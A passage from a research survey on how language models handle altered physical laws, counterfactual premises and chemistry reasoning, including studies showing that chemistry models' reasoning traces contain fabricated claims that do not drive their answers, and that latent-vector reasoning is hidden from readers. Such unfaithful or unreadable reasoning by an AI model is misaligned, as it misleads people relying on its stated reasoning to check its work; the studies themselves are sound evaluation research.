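| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The judge that did better in the Aristotelian world did worse in the other two. In Decay World, the GPT judge checked answers for more than 20 banned words. It sometimes reported words that were not in the answer, and more often objected to words that were not on the list. Sixteen of its 18 disputed verdicts had one of these faults, yet the human agreed with six of the 18, so at least four verdicts were right for the wrong reason. A simple text search would catch any reported words missing from the answer. Mistakes that both judges made would still go undetected, because the human reviewed only the cases on which they disagreed.

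### Discovering altered laws by experiment

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) let the model run experiments in a simulated world. They made 108 new laws by changing the operations or exponents in 12 real laws of physics. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses input values, receives the results and proposes a formula. It gets credit if the formula has the right mathematical form, whatever the values of the physical constants.

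Each altered law appears both alone and inside two larger systems, where other equations obscure its effects. "Easy" laws have one or two changes from the real law, and "hard" ones have three to six. The table gives the percentage of laws recovered by four of the 11 models.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
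| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

The first three models recovered nearly 90% of the easy laws, so reversion to the textbook law cannot be their main problem. Even a single change makes the textbook law wrong, so a model that reverted to it would fail on the easy laws too. The three models' scores fell when the formula or the surrounding system became more complicated. GPT-4.1 did badly even on the easy laws. It also wrote under 3,000 tokens per task, compared with about 19,000 for GPT-5.

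In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds that differ from reality in more than their formulas. Some contain invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that vary over time. The model places test particles, receives their paths and submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. To pass a world, the model needs an accurate program and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 21.7% and 36.4%.

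Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation. In one world, a model missed that the force changed over time because it had measured at too few moments. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of any model, but it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. It failed mostly because it never considered the right kind of law. Familiar physics may limit the theories a model tries without determining its answer, which would be a subtler effect of prior knowledge.

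Newer models still struggle to recover exact laws. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) paired real laws with altered versions and gave models the same kind of task for both. Given four observations chosen in advance, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula in 66.7% of its attempts at 20 classical laws, but neither it nor any of the other eight models recovered the formula for any altered law. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the real laws keeps models from accepting altered ones. Another possible explanation is that four observations may be enough to confirm a familiar formula but too few to identify a new one.

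Another of their tests supports the second explanation. The model received both the real and the altered formula and had to determine which one applied. On laws from papers published in 2026, GPT-6 Astra predicted accurately after one experiment in over 95% of cases, whether the law was real or altered. It evidently abandons a published law readily when the evidence contradicts it and the alternative is provided. When it had no candidate formulas but could choose its own experiments, it recovered the exact altered law only 16.7% of the time, although its explanations scored 0.988 out of 1. GPT-6 Astra also judged those explanations, including its own. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models often fit a polynomial, a flexible sum of powers, instead of looking for a physically meaningful formula.

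Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, studied how memory affects such searches. They took 118 problems from the scientific literature, altered a published formula for each, usually by adding terms, and let 14 models query a simulator. GPT-6 recovered the full altered law in 42% of cases, the most of any model. They also checked which published formulas the models could write from memory. When all 14 models could write the formula, they recovered at least the published part of the law in 92% of cases, compared with 61% when none could. The models recovered the full law in 12–13% of cases in both groups.

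Memory therefore helped models find the familiar part of the law but not the rest. Among the runs that found the published part, about 13% found the whole law when the formula was well known, compared with about 20% when it was not. A model that recognises a formula may stop looking too soon. However, the runs that found an unfamiliar formula probably came more often from the strongest models, which may explain part of the difference.

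Model judges did better in these studies than in Zhang's. Zheng and colleagues report 98.3% agreement between their judge and human experts. Huang and colleagues found that their judge of formulas agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is a narrower task than deciding whether a paragraph contains a Newtonian idea, a question that often has no definite answer.

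In all of these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test without that hint, in which models explored scenes with altered physics and were given no research task. Only one of 12 models made any discoveries.

### A premise against stored knowledge

Stating a false premise is simpler than simulating a world, but the model then has to combine the premise with true facts from memory. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that the tower is in Paris.

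GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Their accuracy was 90–100% when the premise agreed with common knowledge. It fell to 60–75% when the premise added something new, such as heavy rain making a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5's result is surprising given that it scored 90% on the simplest altered laws in *NewtonBench*. The model may be more likely to apply a changed law when it has evidence for the law than when the prompt only asserts it, or it may have trouble combining a false premise with true facts. The questions may also be unclear. In one, the prompt states that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the model must decide whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended reasoning is that more desert means more cacti, but too much rain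 also rots cactus roots, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the premise replaces real knowledge or adds to it. A score near 50% is weak evidence of an inability to reason when the questions are this unclear.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 such questions with worked explanations raised its accuracy to about 90% on premises that added information, but improved it only slightly on premises that contradicted existing knowledge. To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with false premises. The models first learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise. This gives the right answer to the Eiffel Tower question ("Italy") but the wrong one when the premise is irrelevant, as in "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The models never did well on irrelevant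 premises, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples.

Fine-tuning on a new answer format without false premises worked perfectly, so further training was not harmful in itself. When the researchers mixed the false-premise questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) similarly found in *Counterfactual reasoning* that small models trained from scratch on what-if problems in simple statistics learned to solve them. The difficulty therefore seems to come from adding the skill late, at least in small models, and not from the basic design of the networks.

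### Is reverting to real laws a mistake?

Most people who ask a physics question want to know about the real world, so a false law in a prompt is most likely a mistake. A model that uses the real law without saying so may be more helpful than one that follows the prompt. Developers also train models to be factual. Yamin and colleagues think this helps explain why commercial models keep relying on stored knowledge, while their own small models, which had no such training, relied too much on the premise. On this view, reverting to the real law is a learned preference and is weak evidence about whether the model can reason.

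The usual reply is that explicit instructions remove the ambiguity. Zhang's prompt warned that the physics might be unfamiliar and told the model to accept the observations as given, and Wiemann and colleagues included a similar warning. Some responses clearly reflected the instruction. In one Aristotelian run, Claude's response included a promise not to "silently import a standard-physics answer", but Zhang counted that remark as a lapse because it named the real-world result.

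Such instructions make clear that the real law may not hold, but they don't specify how far the change extends. Taken literally, Decay World's rule would also shrink a pendulum's length, although none of the observations include this effect. A model has to fill these gaps, and real physics is a sensible source.

The ratio errors are harder to defend as sensible defaults. A model that distrusted Decay World could have predicted that the flywheel would keep spinning at the same speed, as it would in the real world without friction. Instead, the models accepted that everything decays, in many cases stated the correct rate, and then calculated with a relation that the observations contradict.

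Researchers could separate preference from inability by varying how firmly the prompt insists on the false law. Clearer instructions should weaken a preference but not an inability. Researchers could also ask first for a simple consequence of the false law, as Wu and colleagues did with counting in base 9. To check the model's arithmetic, they could pose the same problems under the real law.

### Altered rules in chemistry

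Researchers have hardly applied this design to chemistry-tuned models. The closest work tests whether a system can discover a hidden relationship. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) scores whether a system recovers the true mechanism through experiments. It uses a benchmark called ActiveSciBench-Chem, which Zhao and colleagues list among those with altered laws. Huang and colleagues tested 14 models on an altered version of the Beer–Lambert law, which chemists use to calculate a solution's concentration from how much light it absorbs. All 14 recovered the published form, but none recovered the full altered law. Neither test measures whether a model trained to predict reactions can follow a changed rule of reactivity.

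Such a test would be easy to build. A prompt could state that fluorine on a benzene ring directs Friedel–Crafts acylation to the meta position instead of para, and that all other chemistry is unchanged. The expected product of fluorobenzene and acetyl chloride would then change from CC(=O)c1ccc(F)cc1 to CC(=O)c1cccc(F)c1, and a program could check the answer. A model that predicted the para product would have used real chemistry instead of the stated premise.

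The second possibility is a serious concern with a specialist model. Fine-tuning on prompts that contain only reactants and a standard instruction doesn't train a model to use anything else in the prompt, so its failure might show only that it disregards extra text. The researcher should therefore also ask the model directly where the stated rule puts the new group, and give the same problem to the general model it was fine-tuned from. If the general model predicts meta and the specialist predicts para, the narrow training has probably reduced the model's ability to reason from a premise.

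## Checking and corrupting the reasoning that chemistry models write

If a specialist model predicted the para product despite a stated rule, its reasoning trace might help explain why. The trace might show the rule misapplied, or not include it at all. A trace explains an answer only if the answer depends on its contents, and the explanation is sound only if those contents are true. Chemistry is well suited to testing both conditions because a program can check many of the statements in a trace, and a researcher can corrupt one of them to see whether the answer changes.

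Wang and colleagues, who built Chem-R, present its reasoning traces as chemically sound. They had chemists with PhDs rate a random sample of 50 responses from Chem-R and three other models, and Chem-R got the highest average on all six criteria. Such ratings measure which model's explanations experts prefer, but not how often individual statements are false or whether the model used them to reach its answer.

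### Statements that a program can check

A program can check a trace's claims about functional groups without anyone judging how convincing the explanation sounds, because whether a molecule contains a given group depends only on its structure. To check for a carboxylic acid, the program searches for a carbon with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another oxygen that carries a hydrogen. Nicotinamide has no such carbon, but it does have one with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen, so a claim that it contains a carboxylic acid is wrong and a claim that it contains an amide is right. For MolecularIQ, by contrast, Bartmann and colleagues used a language model to rate the traces, and chemists validated only a subset of its judgments.

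Li and colleagues, whose synonym control is described earlier, built a checker of this kind. It finds mentions of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule by matching phrases against a fixed list, then uses RDKit to look for each one in the relevant structures. They applied it to 16,107 responses from each of four models: Chem-R, ChemDFM-R, ether0 and a small general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Three of the twelve tasks were writing a molecule from a description, describing a molecule, and working back from a product to its starting materials. In the other nine, the models had to create, edit or improve molecules.

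A claim counts as fabricated if the trace mentions a functional group that is absent from the question, the model's answer and, where the task has one, the reference answer. In one case, Chem-R's trace described nitrogen in a molecule that has none, but the model then wrote the correct SMILES string.

This definition is lenient, because a trace can assign a group to the wrong molecule or the wrong position without penalty, as long as the group occurs somewhere relevant. The checker also misses any claim phrased in words that aren't on its list. One of the researchers reviewed 257 of the extracted claims without knowing which model had written them, and found that the checker had extracted 249 (96.9%) correctly. The review didn't measure how many claims the checker had missed, so the frequencies below apply only to claims it recognised.

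### Fabricated claims beside correct answers

All four models regularly fabricated claims. About 14% of the most reliable model's claims were fabricated, compared with 22.6% of Chem-R's.

Training methods help explain why. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended on the format of the response and whether the answer was correct, so a false statement in the trace did not lower the reward if the answer was right. They also used a language model to remove poor reasoning from the examples they collected between stages, but this is a much looser check than comparing each claim with the molecule's structure.

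Chem-R's training history fits this explanation. Its developers started from a general model that fabricated 34.7% of its claims about molecules. Fine-tuning on chemistry lowered the rate to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers left it practically unchanged at 22.6%.

The table shows how correct answers and truthful traces were related when Chem-R wrote molecules from 3,300 descriptions.

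| Answer | No fabricated claim found | At least one fabricated claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% | 59% |

About 31% of the exactly correct answers came with at least one fabricated claim, compared with about 37% of the wrong answers. Li and colleagues also gave each trace a fabrication score from 0 to 100, which averaged 6.4 for correct answers and 6.8 for wrong ones. The correlation between this score and correctness was practically zero (less than 0.02 in magnitude). It was −0.04 for describing molecules and −0.05 for working back from products.

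The definition of fabrication may hide part of the relationship. When Chem-R's answer is exactly correct, the answer and the reference are the same molecule, so a claim has to fit that molecule or the question. When the answer is wrong, they are different molecules, and a group found in either counts as supported, so a trace that faithfully describes the model's own wrong molecule passes. Checking claims against the reference alone would probably show more errors in traces that end in wrong answers. It would not change the 31%, because the two methods give the same result for correct answers.

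### Corrupting the trace and the question

A fabricated claim alongside a correct answer suggests that the model didn't use the claim, but it could have used it and corrected the error later. To find out, Li and colleagues altered traces and had Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and Chem-R-Faithful write new answers from them. Chem-R-Faithful is a version of Chem-R that they had trained further to avoid fabricated claims. The table shows Chem-R's results, only for questions it originally answered correctly.

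| Change | Answers tested | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functional groups in the trace | 4,950 | 7% |
| Wrong functional groups in the question | 669 | 41.3% |
| Synonyms for functional groups in the trace | 4,936 | 2.3% |
| Another molecule's trace in place of the whole trace | 4,950 | about 30% |

The second row covers the 669 answers that have results for both the trace and the question. Corrupting the trace made only 5.1% of these same answers wrong, so the gap between 5.1% and 41.3% isn't due to a difference in the items. Across the three models and all the tasks, corrupting functional groups made 1–11% of correct answers wrong when done in the trace and 16–78% when done in the question.

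A more sensitive test gave a similar result. Li and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer before and after each change. In Chem-R, replacing one functional group in the trace lowered the average probability of each piece of the answer by less than 0.1%, about the same as replacing a word with a synonym. The same functional group replacement in the question lowered it by about 18%. However, this test changed only one mention in the trace, so the correct group could still appear elsewhere. The test in the table replaced every functional group the program recognised in the trace, so it is stronger evidence.

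The comparison with the question needs care because corrupting the question changes the task. If a description mentions a carboxylic acid and the researcher replaces it with an amide, the original molecule no longer fits. A model that uses the question properly should change its answer, even though the scoring program will mark the new answer wrong. The 41.3% is therefore evidence that Chem-R uses the question, as it should. Arguably, the more troubling result is that Chem-R still gave the original molecule in most cases. It may have recognised a familiar description, or the rest of the description may have been enough to identify the molecule.

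A corrupted trace, by contrast, conflicts with the unaltered question, and a sensible reader would trust the question over the trace. So when the answer stayed the same, the model may have processed the false claim and rejected it.

The trace may also repeat information that the model can get from the question. Li and colleagues tested this by separating claims that restated the question from claims that the model had derived. Corrupting either kind had almost no effect on the probability of the answer, so restating the question can't be the whole explanation. But derived claims can also be redundant, because the model can derive them again while writing the answer. For example, a description that names nicotinamide implies an amide without mentioning one, and the model can infer the amide each time it needs it.

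A researcher could test for redundancy by letting the model write its trace, then deleting the functional group from the question before the model answers. If the model still gives the same answer with the trace intact, but not when the trace is also corrupted, it can use the claim in the trace as a backup when it has no other source. The 1–11% figure would then understate how much the model can rely on its trace.

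Replacing the whole trace with another molecule's caused far more errors than corrupting the functional groups, which shows that something else in the trace affects the answer. It doesn't show how much the model needs its own trace, because the swap both removes useful material and adds misleading material, and either could cause errors. About 70% of the correct answers stayed correct, so the question evidently influences the answer more than the trace does in most cases.

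### Drafted structures as working notes

Chem-R often writes pieces of SMILES in its traces before it gives the final string. For nicotinamide, a model might first write c1cccnc1, the ring without the amide group. Li and colleagues replaced these pieces with valid strings for the wrong structure and left the surrounding prose unchanged. This turned 11.4% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 5.7% when they corrupted functional groups in the same set of traces.

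The rate was almost the same, at 11.5%, among the traces that contained only partial structures, which were 77% of those with drafts. The effect is therefore probably not just the model copying the last line of drafts that already give the complete answer. Replacing the draft with a blank placeholder did less harm than replacing it with a wrong structure, so the model seems to use the draft to some extent, although it can often answer without it.

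The evidence for released models is modest. Li and colleagues use ChemDFM-R as a contrast because only 8% of its correct traces contain a draft. Corrupting those drafts made 7.3% of the answers wrong, not far below the 11.4% for Chem-R. The experiment also has no counterpart to the synonym control. Rewriting a draft as a different SMILES string for the same structure would provide one and show how much of the damage comes from any change to the text. The clearest result is for Chem-R-Faithful, where wrong drafts spoiled 31.9% of correct answers but wrong functional groups spoiled only 1.8%.

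No interventions of this kind exist for ether0. Li and colleagues instead estimated mathematically how sensitive its answers were to each piece of the trace. Pieces of SMILES had 1.6 times the average influence, and words for functional groups had 0.6 times. In Chem-R, the SMILES pieces had 2.5 times the average. In ChemDFM-R they had 1.2 times, and the influential parts seemed to be names, positions and descriptions of the molecule's core. These estimates suggest which parts of a trace to test, but they don't show what would happen if someone changed the text.

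Li and colleagues conclude that the trace works as a scratchpad for intermediate notes, but not as a faithful explanation of the answer. A chemist might likewise sketch part of a molecule, work out the answer from the sketch, and write a careless remark beside it. The page would be useful, but the remark would be a poor guide to how the chemist got the answer. This account fits the results better than the simpler views that the answer follows from the stated claims or that the trace has no effect on it. Corrupting the claims does less damage than the first view predicts, and replacing the whole trace does some damage, which the second view rules out.

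Results from Wang and colleagues, who developed Chem-R, also suggest that reasoning traces contribute little on some tasks. The team trained versions of the model without some of its training stages. A version trained only on questions and answers predicted 83% of reaction products correctly, while the full model, with distilled reasoning and reinforcement learning, predicted 82%. When predicting reactants from products, they scored 40% and 39%. The extra stages did help with choosing reagents, raising the score from 55% to 69%. A model trained without traces may solve problems differently from one trained with them, so this comparison can't establish how the full Chem-R solves them. It does show that a model of this size can learn to predict these products without writing any reasoning.

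All of this concerns claims about structure, mostly functional groups. Much of a chemist's reasoning is about other things, such as which atom attacks, why one site reacts faster, or whether a solvent matters, and the checker can't assess it. Kimi K3's trace for joining an acid to 5-aminoisoquinoline would probably pass even though it has the wrong nitrogen attacking, because the molecule does contain both nitrogens. Claims about mechanism might be false more often than claims about functional groups, and might also matter more to the answer.

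### Right answers with wrong steps

A program can check more kinds of step only if the model writes them in a predictable form. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with ChemCoTBench-V2, a benchmark of 5,620 questions in 18 groups of tasks. The model has to fill in a template designed with chemists. For a reaction, it must give the reacting groups, the type of reaction, the mechanism, the product and the bond that forms. A program then gives separate scores for the final answer, the completeness of the template and the correctness of the steps.

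Software can compute the answer to some steps, such as the number of rings in a molecule. For other steps, the program compares the model's entry with a reference trace. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were given the correct final answer and wrote candidate reference traces. The researchers kept the traces that passed automated checks.

Guo and colleagues tested eight large general models. In one example, Qwen3.5 Plus gave the correct product of a reaction but named the wrong type of reaction in its reasoning. The gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy was largest on a task that asks whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule. The models answered correctly 86.9% of the time on average, but every step matched the reference in only 29.9% of responses. Even if all the fully matching responses had correct answers, about two-thirds of the correct answers had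 at least one mismatched step.

A mismatched step does not always mean the chemistry is wrong, however. In the same task, the model has to write the canonical SMILES and the molecular formula of both molecules. A model can correctly identify two strings as the same molecule even if it can't produce the program's canonical form, and long molecular formulas are easy to miscount. Errors like these show that the model can't carry out the procedure it has written down, but it may still compare the molecules soundly in a way the template doesn't capture.

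The same applies to editing molecules, where many of the failures were in counting rings and atoms. When asked to remove a group, Qwen3.5 Plus was right 96.7% of the time and matched every reference step 91% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 85.3% of the time but matched every step only 23% of the time. Scoring only the answers would hide the much larger difference in the steps, but GPT-5.2 would seem much worse at editing than it is if judged by its steps alone.

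Models can also write well-formed steps without reaching the right answer. In one task, they ranked three sets of reaction conditions by expected yield. Their steps passed the program's basic checks 99.4% of the time but matched the reference only 11.6% of the time. They picked the best conditions in about 35% of cases, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Although the traces were laid out as comparisons, they apparently contained almost no useful information about yields.

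Three chemists independently judged the steps in a sample of 300 traces. The program agreed with their majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, close to the 90.1% agreement among the chemists. Most disagreements were on tasks with more than one valid route to the answer, such as ranking conditions and working back from a product. Guo and colleagues therefore describe a match as agreement with the benchmark, not as proof that other reasoning would be wrong.

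ChemCoTBench-V2 records whether steps are correct without altering them, so most of its results can't show whether the answer depends on them. In one experiment that comes closer to showing this, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether two strings matched with 63.7% accuracy when it answered in its own way and 86.3% when it filled in the template, although it got every step of the template right in only about 24% of cases. Writing the steps seems to have helped even when some were wrong. When the researchers supplied correct intermediate results, accuracy rose to 100%. The model can clearly use such results, although on this task they may nearly reveal the answer.

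### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some developers have responded to the weaknesses of written reasoning by having the model reason without writing. A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Normally it turns the last vector into a piece of text and reads that text back in before continuing. In *LatentChem* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the model instead uses that vector directly as its next input. It does this ten times by default before writing its response. After each step, it also uses the vectors to update its internal representation of the molecule.

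LatentChem first learned from written traces. In its last stage of training, Ye and colleagues rewarded only the format, validity and correctness of the answer, and the model stopped writing out its steps. It beat a comparable model with written reasoning in 59.88% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning had moved into the vectors, citing as evidence that replacing the early vectors with random noise generally made the answers worse.

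Noise might do this simply by putting the model into a state that never occurred in training. In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) therefore used a gentler test that resembles the whole-trace swap in Chem-R. They let LatentChem process molecule A, replaced its ten vectors with those it had produced for molecule B, and had it answer the question about A. If the vectors hold reasoning about a particular molecule, the answer should get worse or move towards the answer for B.

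Neither happened to any clear extent. The model described 200 molecules and modified 100 more in each of six tasks, such as making a molecule more soluble. After the swap, its scores on the six tasks were 94.5–103.3% of the original scores. Its description scores, which measure word overlap with a reference description, were almost unchanged. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar each answer was to molecule B, and found no reliable change on any of the seven tasks. None of the 600 modified molecules was identical to B or to the model's usual answer for B. The wording of most descriptions changed, but it did not move closer to a description of B.

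Removing the vectors altogether had a much larger effect. The score for descriptions fell from 0.156 to 0.061, mainly, it seems, because the model organised its response differently. With the vectors, it usually answered at once, in about 123 words. Without them, it wrote numbered steps and then an answer of about 17 words, although the total length hardly changed. The scoring program reads only the final answer, so it gave no credit for correct chemistry in the steps. When another language model compared the complete responses for factual correctness, it did not clearly favour those written with the vectors.

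When Lu and colleagues replaced the vectors with a fixed sentence asking for a detailed paragraph as the final answer, they closed 57.1% of the gap in the description score. They tried this instruction only on descriptions. The change of format is a less obvious explanation for the losses on two other tasks, designing molecules to act on the proteins JNK3 and DRD2, because those scores depend on the molecule and not on the length of the answer. Without the vectors, they fell to 57.5% and 75.5% of their original levels, respectively.

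Even on those tasks, though, the vectors didn't have to be made for the molecule in question. Lu and colleagues averaged the vectors from 40 other molecules and used that average for every input in a task. Scores stayed between 96.7% and 101.6% of the originals. They compare the vectors to a soft prompt, a set of numbers that developers tune to steer a model and then reuse for every input. The model could then reason about the particular molecule while writing its answer, since it still has the whole question.

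The main weakness of the swap is that LatentChem's vectors hardly differ between molecules, so exchanging them is bound to have little effect. About 96% of their variation in the description task follows a pattern shared by all molecules, and a typical swap changed the vectors less than the mildest noise the researchers tried. The vectors do contain some information about the molecule, since a simple statistical model could partly predict the number of rings from them, but LatentChem's representation of the input contained more. That representation stayed in place during the swap, including the updates the vectors had already made to it. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues left out the updates and used the averaged vectors, and the scores did not drop substantially.

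They also trained their own models, whose vectors differed more from one molecule to another. Swapping the vectors changed these models' scores for descriptions by less than half a percent, and the share of reactions predicted correctly by at most one percentage point. But these models did about as well with the vectors removed, so the small changes show only that the models did not depend on the vectors.

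Swapping a model's internal vectors between problems can reveal that its answer depends on a stored intermediate result. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a very small model trained on chains of arithmetic. The task is to multiply two numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by a third number and add 1 again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16. For 2, 3 and 5, they are 7 and 36. If the model uses a stored intermediate result, replacing the first problem's vectors with the second's should change its answer from 16 to 36.

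Liang and Pan found that swaps of this kind did flip the model's predictions, mainly at the start of the hidden reasoning and in its first two steps. In another test, they corrupted the second number, then restored single vectors from an uncorrupted run. Restoring a vector recovered the correct answer around 80% of the time at the first step and around 70% at the second, but never at later steps. On longer chains, the vectors usually held only the last one or two intermediate results.

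The arithmetic model had to compute an intermediate result that the researchers knew. LatentChem's tasks have no such required step, and the model can access the molecule again at any time. A fairer test in chemistry would use a problem with a known intermediate, such as a two-step synthesis in which the first product determines the second. Swapping in the vectors from a synthesis with a different first product but the same second reagent should then change the model's answer to a predictable molecule.

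## Damaging a reasoning trace midway and seeing whether the model recovers

When Li and colleagues corrupted Chem-R's reasoning traces, the model only had to write an answer from the altered text. A researcher can also damage a trace partway through and let the model continue reasoning, so that it can detect and repair the damage.

Reasoning models are fairly good at finding mistakes when asked to. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, located the first wrong step in 90.3% of worked solutions to multistep arithmetic problems, compared with 44.0% for the older GPT-4. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports these figures, and its main experiment tests whether nine open-weight reasoning models also catch errors in their own traces without being asked.

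### Seven changes at five points

The researchers used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They split each model's trace into steps and picked the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They made one of seven changes at that step and deleted the rest of the trace.

| Type | Change |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Add one correct step written by another model |
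| Harmless | Paraphrase the whole trace so far |
| Noise | Insert random characters into the last step until they make up a third of it |
| Noise | Replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | Add a wrong step |
| Misleading | Add a made-up mathematical fact |
| Misleading | Replace the last step with the start of some reasoning about another topic |

The model then continued from the altered text eight times, which produced about 2.9 million continuations in total.

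One problem is to find a two-digit number *N* such that writing a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times *N*. This means 500 + *N* = 9*N* − 12, so *N* = 64. The made-up fact for this problem was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model generated "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the question.

### Recovery in mathematics

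After a wrong step in a mathematics trace, eight of the nine models recovered and reached the correct answer in more than 91% of continuations, regardless of where the step occurred. Repeated errors did little additional harm to the strongest models. In logic problems with five wrong steps, each followed by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, QwQ-32B was still right 99.1% of the time. The accuracy of the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

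EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B were exceptions. EXAONE-Deep-32B, one of the largest models, was right in only 48.7% of mathematics continuations after an early step was replaced with reasoning about another topic. It seems to have followed the new topic without returning to the original problem. QwQ-32B had trouble with Wikipedia paragraphs, and was right less often when they came late in the trace (76.5%) than early (84.7%).

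Von Recum and colleagues conclude that larger models recover better and that early damage is worse. The scores fit both conclusions, but the models' general reliability explains much of the pattern. The results don't include continuations of an untouched trace, so the closest control is adding a correct step written by another model. The table compares adding a correct step with adding a damaging one for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in mathematics.

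| Position in the trace | After a correct step | After a wrong step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 90.6% | 87.9% | 2.7 points |
| 90% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 2.9 points |

The error lowered scores by about three points at every position. The rest of the timing effect also appears when the step is correct, presumably because a model with less of the problem left to solve has fewer chances to make a mistake. A late trace may also already contain the answer. Model size made some difference to the error's effect, since an early wrong step lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's score by only 0.2 points. But most of the gap between the two models' scores was also present after a correct step.

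Paraphrasing reduced accuracy far more than inserting a wrong step did. When another model reworded the first tenth of the trace, six of the nine models reached the correct answer in only 78–86% of mathematics continuations. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 81.3%, compared with 98.8% after a wrong step. Its score after paraphrasing rose to 96.9% at the 90% point.

### Recovery in science

The science problems came from SciBench, a set of college-level questions, and JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance exams. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer after a change 10% of the way through the reasoning trace.

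| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Another topic | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 51.6 | 97.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 89.6 | 77.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 85.9 | 70.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.8 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 89.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
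| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 86.5 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 78.2 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 75.3 | 66.7 |

Scores after a wrong step are mostly lower than in mathematics, but so are scores after a correct step. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had solved all of these problems once, yet it got only 79.8% of them right when it continued from a correct step. The selection effect described earlier probably explains some of that loss. Compared with the correct-step control, a wrong step lowered the scores of the two weakest models by between four and five points and those of the others by less than one.

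Von Recum and colleagues write that inserted noise did the most harm in science, but in their own figures early paraphrasing did the most harm to the five R1-Distill models, which were distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1. With early paraphrasing, R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell 24 points below the control, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B each fell only about one point. This comparison can't show whether distillation caused the larger drops by tying the reasoning to one style of writing, because the models differ in too many other ways.

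These results are better evidence about calculation than about scientific knowledge. The prompt that produced the false facts told a model to act as an "evil mathematician" and make up a theorem, lemma or definition. If the researchers used the same prompt for the science problems, they planted few false claims about physics or chemistry, and such claims might be harder to catch than faulty algebra.

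### Doubt, style and length

Paraphrasing did a lot of damage even though GPT-5.1 judged that it kept the content of 98 of 100 science traces. Von Recum and colleagues think this happened because the rewriting removed the model's expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check".

Another model labeled the sentences that express doubt about the preceding reasoning. In untouched traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share jumped right after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. In paraphrased text it was only 6.8%, and it stayed low, at 7.6%, in the model's continuation. Several models also stopped much sooner. Three of the R1 models wrote traces about 60% shorter than their originals.

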